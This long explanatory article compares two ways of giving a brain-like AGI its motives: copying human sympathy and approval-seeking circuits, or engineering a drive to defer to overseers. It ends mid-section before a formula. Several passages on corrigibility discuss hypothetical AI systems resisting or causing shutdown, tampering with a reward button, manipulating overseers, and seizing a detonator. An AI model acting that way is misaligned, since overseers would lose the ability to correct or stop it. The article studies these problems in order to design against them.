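# Specifying Prosocial or Deferential Reward Circuitry for a Brain-Like AGI: How Hard Is Each?

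## How a brain-like AGI would get its motives

A brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical machine that can do any mental task people can and learns by algorithms similar to the human brain's. Its motives would come from a reward function, which is code that scores each moment as good or bad for the learner. The programmers would have to decide what that code rewards. One proposal is to imitate the innate drives behind human sympathy, attachment and the wish for approval. Another is to engineer a drive, found in no animal, to defer to the people in charge of the system. How hard each would be to specify depends on how such a mind acquires motives.

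Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute. He published a fifteen-post series on brain-like AGI in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) summarizes the changes.

### A contested premise

Today's leading AI systems are built on large language models (LLMs), networks that learn mostly from huge volumes of text. Byrnes thinks something else will eventually overtake them. In the 2025 edition of his yearly review, *My AGI safety research*, he argues that human intelligence comes from one fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than LLMs. He argues that nobody understands it yet, but that someone will one day reverse-engineer or reinvent it. He also guessed that LLM-style training would level off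 before reaching AGI, though he admitted that it had not done so yet. Byrnes (2026), the edition of 4 December, repeats the premise about the cortex. In his January revision, he gives 5 to 25 years for a superintelligent version, but allows that it could take more or less time.

Plenty of people think he is wrong. When OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's Greg Brockman told reporters that for him personally AGI had arrived, a remark that Reece (2026), in *Reaching AGI*, quotes. That is an executive's opinion of his own product, and it turns on a word with no agreed meaning. (Byrnes says he does not care where the line falls. In January his example of what LLMs could not do was to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.)

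Forecasts based on measured progress are harder to dismiss. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual events with their own scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Progress on their quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they raised to roughly 75% in July. At 65%, the same takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, although they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it. That would leave little time for a rival paradigm to reach superintelligence first.

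Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) questions how different a new AI paradigm would have to be from the current one. It argues that because the brain is a neural network, an AGI will very likely be one too, and will probably use deep learning. Such an AGI might then have a lot in common with LLMs.

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes other researchers who favour loosely brain-inspired designs, including Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. Adam Marblestone, who is sympathetic to Byrnes, writes in the magazine Asterisk that many AI researchers believe large enough LLMs need neither continual learning nor an explicit model of the world. If they are right, he says, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety. Any comparison of the two drives therefore assumes that somebody will build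 a brain-like AGI.

### Reward, world-model and value

Byrnes classes brain-like AGI as "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning" in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). The phrase unpacks fairly easily.

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. The reward function is the rule that computes this number. The same learning algorithm can become good at chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning. A model-based learner also builds a world-model, a web of learned concepts about what leads to what, which it uses to predict the results of a plan before acting on it.

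The critic is a learned estimate of value, meaning the total reward that a situation or plan is likely to bring over time. A learner needs one because rewards tend to come late. The textbook way to train it, temporal-difference learning, compares each estimate with what happens one step later:

error = r + γ·V(new) − V(old)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the estimated value of a situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If the error is positive, the learner raises its estimate for the old situation. After enough repetitions, the smell of cooking acquires value because food tends to follow. *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (Byrnes, 2024) connects the same algorithm to a proposed brain circuit that can make predictions such as "I'm likely to eat in the next 10 minutes". The actor comes up with thoughts and actions and keeps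 those that the critic rates highly.

The programmers write the reward, but the system acts on its learned estimate of value, and its explicit goals develop from the reward and learning together. Humans, for example, have no innate drive to get out of debt. They come to want it because older drives and a great deal of learning together make debt look bad.

A world-model alone supplies no motives. In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador distinguishes knowing from caring. A system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by model-based reinforcement learning. If its reward is set to zero everywhere, it will make random moves forever and will not start pursuing justice.

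### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

Byrnes finds the same arrangement in the brain. *Two subsystems* (2026), the third post of the series, assigns more than 90% of the human brain's volume to a learning subsystem that includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. This subsystem starts life with random settings and useless outputs, and learns everything it knows within one lifetime. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, where the genome specifies rules for particular situations. One rule produces goosebumps when a person is cold. Another responds to underfeeding by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for finding food, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

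Some of these rules, which Byrnes calls innate drives, send rewards to the learning subsystem. Together they make up the animal's reward function. Byrnes thinks these drives largely explain why a squirrel's cortex learns to bury nuts and a human's learns to seek status, even though the two learning algorithms are very similar.

Each subsystem also has its own senses. A mouse has a visual cortex and a second, cruder visual processor in the brainstem, the superior colliculus. An expanding dark blob overhead usually means a bird, and the genome wires a detector for such blobs directly to the circuit for running away. The genome could not have used the visual cortex for this, because the cortex may or may not learn to represent expanding blobs, and if it does, nothing in the genome determines which neurons will represent them.

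Researchers disagree about whether the cortex starts from scratch. According to Byrnes's survey of the field, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees with him that it does, while most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think evolution equips the cortex with specialised modules. Marblestone is enthusiastic about the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". The dispute matters less to an engineer than it might seem. If Pinker is right, evolution had an easier job than Byrnes supposes, but a programmer who starts an artificial cortex from random settings still begins without those modules.

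### From a skittering shape to the word "spider"

A rule in the brainstem can respond to a blob, but people also respond to thoughts. Byrnes's explanation of how they do this relies on a component he calls the short-term predictor. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) works through an example.

When something small skitters across the floor, a detector in the brainstem picks up the motion and triggers a jolt of arousal. The detector is crude. It fires at centipedes and harmless spiders, and it misses a venomous spider that sits still. Yet a person who hears "there's a spider behind you" also gets the jolt, without seeing anything move.

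The short-term predictor is a small supervised learner (Byrnes, *The short-term predictor*, 2026). It receives a context, which is a broad sample of activity in the world-model, whether or not it is relevant. It also receives a supervisor, which is the signal to predict, and its output is the prediction. Here, the supervisor is the brainstem's reaction. In Byrnes's simplest version, the learner tracks which context lines tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor and connects those lines to the output.

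During the first few encounters, the detector fires while the world-model is representing the animal's shape, its name, and perhaps the cellar where it lives. The predictor links these to the jolt. Later the word alone activates the concept, which drives the predictor. The steering subsystem then responds to the predictor's output as if its own detector had fired, so a sentence can trigger a reaction that the genome tied to a pattern of motion.

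This kind of learning is fast because the supervisor supplies the right answer every time. A reward only indicates how well things went, so the learner must find out by trial and error what it should have done instead. Marblestone, who uses Byrnes's other term for these predictors, "Thought Assessors", reports that the theory calls for perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, each attached to its own innate signal. One of them serves as the critic, predicting how rewarding a thought is overall.

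### The grounding problem

The explanation works for spiders because the brainstem has its own rough spider detector, which provides a training signal. The brainstem has no such detector for most of what people care about.

*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks Byrnes is stupid. The remark stings, and he believes the sting comes from an innate drive to feel liked and admired. But the insult has no characteristic shape or sound. It exists only as a pattern of activity in his world-model, built from concepts of Rita, politics, grammar and tact, all of which he learned after birth. Those concepts are also unlabeled, and inside the learner they amount to a vast number of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184".

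The grounding problem is how a fixed reward rule can respond to a particular learned concept when the rule was written before the concept existed and the concept has no label.

The genome can't simply wire the right neurons to the drive, because nothing in the genome specifies which neurons those are. A learning algorithm isn't a sufficient explanation either, because it needs a supervisor, which leaves open what supplies the correct answer about Rita.

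A programmer is in much the same position as the genome. They can quickly write a line of code that gives one point of reward whenever `overseer_is_satisfied` is true, but before training, nothing in the machine corresponds to that name. After training, something might, at an unknown location among millions of entries. Programmers can do some things evolution couldn't, such as look inside the trained system, but whether these help enough is a large, separate question. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, evolution must have found some solution, because people do feel insulted. His proposed mechanism for sympathy is a guess at that solution.

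### What each drive has to detect

The two proposals require the reward rule to identify different things. Suppose a system is halfway through designing a solar cell, a task it values highly, when the engineer responsible for the system asks it to stop.

A prosocial drive is an innate reward that makes other people's welfare or good opinion matter to the agent. Byrnes describes two main forms. With Sympathy Reward, the agent gets positive reward when it thinks that someone it regards as a friend feels pleasure, and negative reward when it thinks the friend feels bad. Approval Reward is the special case where the friend is thinking about the agent. Either drive has to detect whether a person is involved (as opposed to a teddy bear), whether that person counts as a friend, and what the person is feeling. Approval Reward also has to detect whether the feeling is about the agent.

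The system does not have to recognise her request to stop as a request. The same drive favours stopping if the system expects her to be upset when it carries on, and finishing if it expects her to be so pleased with the finished solar cell that she forgets she objected.

A deference drive is an engineered reward meant to make the agent accept correction, shutdown and instruction from its overseer, the human or humans it is supposed to answer to. The overseer's mood is irrelevant to this drive. The drive has to identify her as the overseer, so that the same words from a passer-by would not count. It also has to register that she has asked the system to stop and what stopping would involve, since leaving a copy of the job running on another machine surely fails to meet the request. If she withdraws the request after the system has talked to her, the drive has to distinguish whether she heard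 a good argument or was manipulated. Designers hope for a disposition called corrigibility, which means helping overseers correct or stop the system without resisting or manipulating them.

Either drive is one term among several in the reward function, so the agent's desire to finish the solar cell can outweigh it. The things a deferential drive must detect also appear harder to specify than those a prosocial drive must detect, because feelings have a counterpart in the agent's own innate reactions, if its designers give it any, while "overseer", "instruction" and "manipulation" have no obvious counterpart there.

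### Byrnes's two routes

The choice between these drives comes from *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of the series, in which Byrnes described two routes. On the "controlled AGI" route, the designers have a specific idea of what the system should try to do, and they use the reward function, tools for inspecting the system and whatever else works to bring that about. His examples range from designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects to "do whatever I ask you to do". On the "social-instinct AGI" route, they reverse-engineer the circuits behind human social and moral intuitions, remove those for traits like schadenfreude and lust for power, and install the rest. They would not know the system's exact goals in advance, and their confidence would come from understanding the process that produced those goals.

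He considers it unknown whether either approach is feasible, and says the two can be combined. Human-like instincts might serve as a backstop in a system built mainly to carry out tasks. He was somewhat more hopeful about social instincts because some humans do turn out kind, while nature has no example of a controlled AGI.

His 2025 review recasts the choice as one between two "sketchy plans". The first is to directly change what the system wants, for instance by making it want to be subservient. The second is to change the reward function that shapes those wants, drawing on human social instincts. A deference drive, as defined above, combines the first plan's aim with the second plan's method. Byrnes came to see the plans as two points on a spectrum and was happy with neither end. He worried that desires planted directly would not survive continued learning, and that human social instincts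 might have their good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a society where nobody is too powerful. In the 2026 *Notes*, he is "much more pessimistic" about the first plan than about the second.

The two drives also appear in Byrnes's table of things that might go into an AGI's steering subsystem. He lists social instincts among the parts of the human steering subsystem that general intelligence does not require. He writes that developers could include them if researchers work out exactly how they operate and then persuade the developers to do so. The next row covers inventions with no precedent in any animal. It includes a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants, with a note that no one knows how to implement it.

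## The case for copying sympathy and approval-seeking

The case for copying human social drives starts from the fact that kind people already exist. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* builds on this, arguing that if humans can steer events toward a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI probably can too, and that if humans cannot, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds.

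The argument depends on some people being genuinely kind, and an old view holds that nobody is. La Rochefoucauld wrote that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain from which self-love expects to gain. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) presents the psychologist Daniel Batson's rival view, the empathy-altruism hypothesis. It holds that sympathy or tenderness for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. An engineer can probably accept some uncertainty about who is right, because in Byrnes's picture a reward is always a signal inside the agent's own brain, but the desires it trains can still be about somebody else's happiness.

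The example of kind people has a more serious limit. Byrnes concedes that some humans make the world worse, and that an AGI would not grow up in a human body and culture. An engineer who wants more than "it sometimes works" has to know the mechanism.

The mechanism might be small enough to write down. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a core claim of Byrnes's approach is that the hardwired circuits behind human motives are relatively simple, whereas an adult's learned knowledge is far too complicated to decipher directly. Byrnes proposed one such circuit, which he calls the "compassion / spite circuit", in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024; third preprint version May 2026).

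### Detecting a person

The circuit starts with innate detectors in the brainstem, similar to the one for skittering shapes. In humans, they respond to faces, voices, eye contact and the way humans walk. Mice have their own set, including detectors for smells. Byrnes is confident that nearly all animals have such detectors, because they treat members of their own species differently when they mate, fight, raise young or huddle together.

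All of these detectors activate the same signal in the steering subsystem, which Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A short-term predictor then learns which thoughts tend to accompany the flag, just as the word "spider" became linked to a jolt of arousal. From then on, merely thinking about a friend in another city can activate the flag.

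The flag indicates that a person is on the agent's mind. It carries no information about how that person feels.

### Controlling what a predictor learns

Reading a feeling requires a predictor that has learned from the right moments. Byrnes gives the example of someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their vision. If the predictor linked the resulting jolt to whatever was in the cortex just then, the person would become nervous about Taylor Swift.

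He thinks the steering subsystem has two ways to prevent this. It can force attention onto the spider, which pushes the daydream out of the cortex. It can also change the predictor's learning rate, which is how much each new experience alters its connections. The predictor learns while the cortex is attending to what the eyes see, but when the cortex is remembering or imagining, the learning rate is zero and the predictor only produces an output.

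One reader doubted that this was selective enough. Someone who sees a spider land on an old exercise bike also pays attention to the bike, but doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that the predictor does learn a little about the bike, the basement and the lighting, but that each link may be too weak to notice unless the experience is repeated. This is a reasonable description of gradual learning, but it defends the theory by assuming fears that nobody can feel.

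### Reading someone else's feelings

Byrnes answers the grounding problem by applying the same two controls to feelings. The cortex builds concepts of a person's own feelings from interoception, the signals from inside the body, such as those from a racing heart. Normally those concepts follow the body's signals. Byrnes proposes that when the conspecific flag turns on, the steering subsystem briefly withdraws attention from these signals. The feeling concepts can then settle into whatever best fits the rest of the cortex's activity, which at that moment is about the other person.

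Byrnes's exchange with another reader sets out the sequence for pleasure:

1. The cortex forms a concept of pleasure from its owner's own experience.
2. It learns that pleasure goes with smiling, since its owner has often smiled when pleased.
3. At times when the owner is attending to their own body, a short-term predictor learns to link the pleasure concept to the steering subsystem's innate pleasure signal.
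4. The owner sees an acquaintance, Zoe, smile. Attention leaves the body, the smile weakly activates the pleasure concept, and the concept weakly activates the predictor.

The steering subsystem now needs only one rule: if the flag is on and the predictor's output indicates pleasure, the pleasure is somebody else's. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation". It lasts a fraction of a second and does not require imagining being Zoe. The same simulation can lead to kindness, envy or gloating.

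The circuit works only if the learning rate is zero in the last step. Zoe's smile puts no pleasure in the observer's body, so a predictor that was still learning would register an error and gradually stop responding to other people's smiles. *Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) gives the similar example of a child who loves tofu and may like the look of feta until tasting it. Likewise, a baby who enjoys hugs might enjoy seeing someone else get one until it learns that it can't feel other people's hugs. Byrnes was arguing against Beren Millidge, who thinks that basic empathy arises by default because thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others overlap. Byrnes agrees that they overlap, and his circuit depends on it, but he thinks the overlap can't motivate anyone for long unless something protects it from correction.

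The steering subsystem must also distinguish Zoe's feelings from the observer's feelings about her. Byrnes imagines Zoe as a tyrannical boss. One predictor of arousal takes sights and sounds as input and learns that conversations with her are stressful. Another takes the feeling concepts as input and responds only if Zoe herself seems stressed, regardless of the observer's history with her.

This method works for feelings and not for much else. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the observer's cortex can represent that fact, but the steering subsystem can't use it because it has no innate signal for saxophones. It does have innate signals for pleasure, pain and arousal, and these can train a predictor from the observer's own experience, before anyone else is involved. An overseer's instruction is much more like the saxophone than like a feeling, which is probably the best reason to think that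 a prosocial drive is easier to specify than a deferential one.

Evolution may have produced a simpler mechanism. The reader who prompted the smile example suggested that people are born with direct responses to facial expressions, which wouldn't require predictors trained on one's own feelings. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That is evidence against a purely visual mechanism but not against innate responses to tone of voice, and the reader had also mentioned voices.

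### From a feeling to a reward

So far the circuit can detect that Zoe is pleased, but it doesn't make her pleasure matter to the observer. Byrnes adds two quantities that make it matter.

One is a "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter. When it is positive, the reading produces Sympathy Reward, which leads to compassion. When it is negative, the signs flip and another person's pain becomes rewarding, which leads to spite and schadenfreude. An extremely negative value is a cue to attack. He suspects that the parameter consists of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, because the hypothalamus handles hunger and fullness that way.

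Byrnes says much less about what sets the parameter. He suggests that it drifts toward "friend" for people who are around when good things happen, such as someone who keeps bringing food. USC Dornsife describes an experiment in which participants came to care more about a person whose joy had become linked to their own rewards, and the attachment outlasted the rewards. The finding fits this idea, but it also fits many other accounts of how people form attachments. Byrnes expects that many innate circuits affect who counts as a friend.

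The other quantity is physiological arousal. A neighbour and a boss may both be friends, but the boss's displeasure hurts more. Byrnes attributes this to a brief jump in arousal when one recognizes the person, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. A bigger jump makes the reward or punishment stronger.

### A worked example

Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram and gives no numbers. Purely as an illustration, it can be written as a product:

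reward = flag × friend value × arousal × inferred pleasure

The flag is 0 or 1. Friend value ranges from −1 (bitter enemy) to +1 (close friend), arousal from 0 to 1, and inferred pleasure from −1 (agony) to +1 (delight). All the values below are invented.

| Case | Flag | Friend value | Arousal | Inferred pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend in pain | 1 | +0.8 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.36 |
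| Enemy in pain | 1 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.9 | +0.27 |
| Stranger in pain, not attended to | 0 | any | any | any | 0 |

The friend's pain is unpleasant for the agent and the enemy's identical pain is enjoyable. The stranger's pain has no effect at all, however bad it is, because the agent is thinking about something else. (A plain product is too simple. Byrnes thinks that very high arousal can also be unpleasant in itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed.)

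The agent also gets more reward from looking away than from helping, unless its help leaves the friend happy. Suppose it can ease its friend's pain from −0.9 to −0.2. Helping improves its reward from −0.36 to −0.08. If it looks away and thinks about lunch instead, the flag goes to 0 and the reward rises to 0.

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) acknowledges this and describes five ways in which the reward can fail to reflect someone's suffering. The most straightforward is inattention. The agent can also stop seeing the sufferer as a person, as a friend or as important, or can come to believe that they are doing fine. Because suffering is unpleasant to contemplate, people have a motive to do all five, and Byrnes is puzzled that anyone keeps looking. He suggests that anxiety draws attention back, and that love and a general interest in other people help. He also thinks people enjoy imagining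 themselves as obviously compassionate people whom others would admire. That pleasure comes from Approval Reward, so on his account sympathy works as well as it does partly because people also want approval.

### Why the same circuit produces approval-seeking

Byrnes claims that the circuit needs no extra part to make Approval Reward depend on whom Zoe's feeling is about, because of when the circuit fires. This is surprising, since that added dependence makes Approval Reward look harder to build than Sympathy Reward.

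The flag's strongest triggers include eye contact, a face turning toward the agent, and someone walking up and saying "hey". At each of those moments, Zoe is thinking about the agent while its circuit detects her feelings. A learner comes to want whatever reliably precedes reward. If most of the agent's social rewards arrive while people are looking at it, they reliably follow Zoe feeling good about the agent, so the agent comes to want her to feel that way.

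Combining this with the friend-or-enemy parameter gives four kinds of reward, to which *Social drives 1* assigns names:

| | Other person is not thinking about the agent | Other person is thinking about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: wants them happy | Approval Reward: wants to be liked and admired |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: wants them to suffer | Provocation Reward: wants to pick fights |

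The timing argument has a gap. Another reader asked how the steering subsystem, which does not understand words, could tell that Zoe was trying to get the listener's attention. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* relies on any human voice triggering the detectors. That would turn the flag on, but it would also do so when Zoe was talking to somebody else.

There is a better case for some innate wish for approval than for this particular circuit. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* points out that children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing. Adults do something similar. Byrnes would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than to learn the same about an obscure official, even if the official could do more for his goals. Sznycer (2019) argues in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* that natural selection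 shaped pride, shame and guilt to manage how much other people value us. None of this shows that sympathy and approval-seeking share a circuit. Byrnes finds the shared circuit elegant, but admits that there could equally well have been two, three or seven circuits.

He has already changed his mind about whose approval counts. He used to think that people want to be liked by those they like. He now thinks that this desire depends on how high-stakes the relationship feels, provided the other person is not an enemy. His nine-year-old son constantly tries to make his parents laugh, but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolized him.

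Approval Reward can also operate when nobody else is present, because a thought alone can trigger it. *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes people giving themselves small doses of this reward by imagining how they look to others, perhaps 10,000 times a day, though that figure is a guess. Byrnes thinks this habit is the basis of pride and explains why people tend to follow norms even when they are sure nobody will find out. The same reward also drives people to seek credit, flatter others and dodge blame. Byrnes still wants Approval Reward in an AGI, partly because sympathy alone would push a powerful system to maximize pleasure whether or not people wanted that.

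### Differences between people

In everyday life, Byrnes does not find that compassionate people care the most about approval, though one might expect this if a single circuit produced both drives. He again attributes this to when the circuit fires. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts when she glimpses someone or overhears a distant voice, but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her circuit fires mainly when people are thinking about her, so she grows up wanting admiration more than she wants others to be happy.

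He suggests that the opposite happens in many autistic people. They respond strongly to a person at the edge of their vision, but may avoid eye contact because it is overwhelming. Their circuit therefore fires mostly when nobody is thinking about them, which leaves their wish for approval weak relative to their compassion.

Byrnes explains sociopathy differently, favouring a simple theory in which sociopaths have unusually low arousal in general. In the formula above, reducing arousal from 0.5 to 0.05 shrinks the punishment for a friend's pain from 0.36 to 0.036. Approval Reward shrinks by the same factor, but hunger keeps its full strength because arousal does not scale it.

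If these explanations were right, a few adjustable settings would determine whether the same machinery produces a kind person, a vain one or a callous one, and a programmer could choose the settings. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes Byrnes's likely next project, which is to use personality research to work out how genetic differences in innate drives lead to different adult dispositions. He thinks nobody has the detailed theory this would take.

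The account is too easy to adjust to fit new cases. One reader of *Social drives 1* raised several awkward ones, including envy of a friend's success, admiration for a rival and pity for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes had an answer to each. He now thinks envy is a kind of frustrated craving, not a social instinct. For rivals and enemies, he proposed that the friend-or-enemy parameter can flip within a second or two as attention moves from one aspect of a person to another. The reader found this plausible but remarked that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went along. Byrnes replied that he was well aware of the risk of inventing explanations after the fact, and that much of his answer had been low-confidence brainstorming.

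The same reader proposed experiments, such as measuring facial muscles while people switch between admiring and condemning someone. Byrnes doubted that they would settle anything, because he could imagine explaining either result. He is probably right about those experiments. But when a theory can explain every possible result of the proposed tests, its success in explaining everyday life is weak evidence that it is true.

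### How sure Byrnes is

Byrnes says he becomes less confident as the account proceeds. The table lists his confidence in each part and his ideas about where it is in the brain, both from *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

| Part | His confidence | Where he would look |
|---|---|---|
| Innate detectors | "Rock-solid" | For sight, the superior colliculus or a neighbouring area; for sound, the inferior colliculus |
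| Conspecific flag | "Rock-solid" | A guess: the medial preoptic hypothalamus |
| Short-term predictors | "Rock-solid" | Mostly the amygdala, the lateral septum or part of the nucleus accumbens |
| Control of attention and learning rate | "Pretty good" | Several possible chemical signals; he does not know the details |
| Reading another's feelings | "Pretty good" | A guess: the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex |
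| Friend-or-enemy parameter | Speculative | Does not know; probably somewhere in the medial hypothalamus |

The least certain part of the circuit is the one that turns a reading of someone's feelings into caring about them. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes writes that as far as he knows, nobody has yet identified the friend-or-enemy neurons. They are probably two of the hundreds of small, unstudied groups of neurons in the hypothalamus. A programmer could copy the circuit without knowing where it is, but the kindness of actual people is evidence for the design only if evolution used it. The most direct way to check that would be to find the neurons and record from them.

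The theory is also new and still changing. In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, his earlier account of why people want to be liked, saying that very little in it was still worth reading. Anyone who had written a reward function based on that account would now have to start again.

### What to install and what to leave out

Some of the copying would be easier for programmers than it was for evolution. Ordinary machine learning can already supply detectors for human faces and speech. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests letting the system watch a lot of YouTube, which could train Sympathy Reward. Videos could not train Approval Reward, because the people in them are not thinking about the viewer, so the system would also have to talk to live humans who react to what it does. Programmers could use a video classifier to control whose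 approval the system cares about. Byrnes notes that parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire. The programmers would also need labelled concepts for human emotions inside the system, but nobody has a complete model of those emotions to guide the labelling.

Byrnes thinks developers can and should leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. The obvious way to do this is to fix the friend-or-enemy parameter at a positive value, so that the system never treats anyone as an enemy. He is not worried that such a system would be a pushover, because sympathy for a bully's victims, together with ordinary reasoning about how to help them, could still lead it to stand up to the bully.

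Byrnes worries that removing spite might damage the part of the circuit that reads feelings. The predictors learn from the agent's own feelings, so an agent that never feels spite gives them no examples of it. Byrnes does not work out what would go wrong. The circuit as he draws it reads only pleasure and displeasure, which a system without spite would still have, so the damage might be small. But he also holds that people first guess that others feel what they themselves would feel in the same situation. A system without spite might therefore expect a man to be sad when his rival is humiliated, and would have to learn from observation that he is delighted.

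In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes leaned toward including spite after all, either at a very low level or only temporarily during training. The later *Notes* keep both options open and add a third, which is to omit spite and engineer a substitute for whatever stops working without it.

The same worry applies to drives other than spite. Byrnes sees basically no use in AGI alignment for the innate drives behind loneliness, lust, play or the wish to be feared. But he thinks leaving out any major human emotion could interfere with a system's ability to read feelings, so a system that has never been lonely might be slow to notice when a person is.

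## The case for an engineered drive to defer

Anyone who copies human sympathy also has to decide what to do with spite, loneliness and the other human social drives. Supporters of deference would instead build a single disposition from scratch, a willingness to let the people responsible for the system correct it.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out the problem of designing such a system when a rational agent normally has reasons to resist correction. The paper led to a standard test case, the shutdown button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) condenses the earlier paper's requirements into five. The system should shut down when someone presses the button. It should not stop people from pressing it, and it should not press the button itself or get somebody else to. Any successors it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise,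 it should do its work.

A system that wants to finish a solar cell has a reason to keep the engineer from pressing its shutdown button, because it can't finish anything while it is off. If its designers make shutdown attractive enough to remove that reason, it has a reason to get itself shut down. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when doing so leaves them worse off. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains that the similar results in the 2015 paper follow directly from maximizing expected utility, which means choosing whatever gives the best result on average.

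### One disposition instead of many

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, blames much of the difficulty on giving the system two goals and hoping that deference overrides the other. In 2024 he proposed making corrigibility the only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a system whose overriding objective is to empower designated humans to guide, correct and control it. Such a system would design a solar cell because someone had asked for one, and would have no wish of its own to finish it.

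Harms also argues that helping a person stay able to correct you is a much simpler idea than human values. Those values are intricate and peculiar to humans, so a training process aimed at them will probably instill some proxy instead. Nayebi has a mathematical reason for preferring a small set of objectives. His earlier work found that alignment runs into complexity barriers when the set grows too large, even for agents with unlimited computing power.

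The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "corrigible" more broadly, for a system that helps its overseers notice its mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He expected a roughly corrigible system to help repair its own flaws. He also proposed agents that take whatever action their overseer would approve of.

Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, argues for a narrower target in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). His system would do what its overseer says, in the sense she meant it, and check with her before doing anything consequential. He compares it to a good employee who, when told to create a European division, does not commit the company to an elaborate plan, however good, because the boss will want a say. Herd thinks developers would then not have to solve ethics before launching an AGI, since people could decide what they want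 as they go along. He mostly has systems built on LLMs in mind, but says the same target could suit an AGI trained by reinforcement learning.

Some of these advantages hold up better than others when deference is compared with a prosocial drive. Independence from neuroscience does hold up, because an engineer can write a rule for deference without knowing where the friend-or-enemy neurons are, or whether they exist. But no animal provides a working example of such a rule, and Herd concedes that no human has a central goal of doing what someone else says.

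The argument about values is weaker here than it looks, because Herd and Harms compare deference with an attempt to give a machine human values outright. Copying social instincts also doesn't require anyone to write those values down, since the programmers write only the drives. But deference adds a way to change course if the values turn out badly.

It could also be hard to make deference the only goal of a brain-like AGI. Byrnes thinks general intelligence requires some innate drives, such as curiosity. If so, the reward function would contain at least one term besides deference while the system was learning, and Harms's worry about competing goals would apply again.

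### A button in the overseer's hand

All of this eventually has to be written as code. Byrnes imagines developers finding a slot in their source code labelled "reward function" and not knowing what to put there. The simplest option is a line that gives reward whenever the overseer presses a button. The overseer tells the system what she wants and presses the button when she is happy with the result.

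If reward comes from a button press, the reward rule only has to detect one electrical signal. It needs no concept of an overseer, an instruction or a shutdown, so the grounding problem disappears. The system would probably be useful too. For example, it will stop work on a solar cell if the person holding the button promises to press it when the system stops.

But the system will learn to want the press itself, and will defer only to get it. Nayebi's first result covers agents that can get reward another way, through a tampering action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. Suppose the best genuine reward is 1 per step, the constant is 2.1, and the discount γ is 0.99. Perfect service forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while tampering now is worth about 208.

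Nayebi concludes that no single reward number can meet all five requirements across every problem that contains such an action, an off switch, and some catastrophes that the reward wrongly counts as mildly good. The proof assumes that tampering is possible and that it earns this much reward. Both assumptions seem plausible for a very capable system and a button on somebody's desk. Until the system is that capable, the arrangement might work well, which could tempt companies to rely on it.

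### Compensation for being shut down

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. The threat gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, rather than making it behave. Armstrong then asks what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the explosion.

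Arbital's *Utility indifference* turns this into a switch between two goals, which it labels X and Y. In the present case, X is finishing the solar cell and Y is shutting down cleanly. The system should not want to prevent the press or to cause it, and it should want to keep the switch working. One way to pursue this is to pay the system, when someone presses the button, for what it loses. The formula on LessWrong's page about *utility indifference* is:

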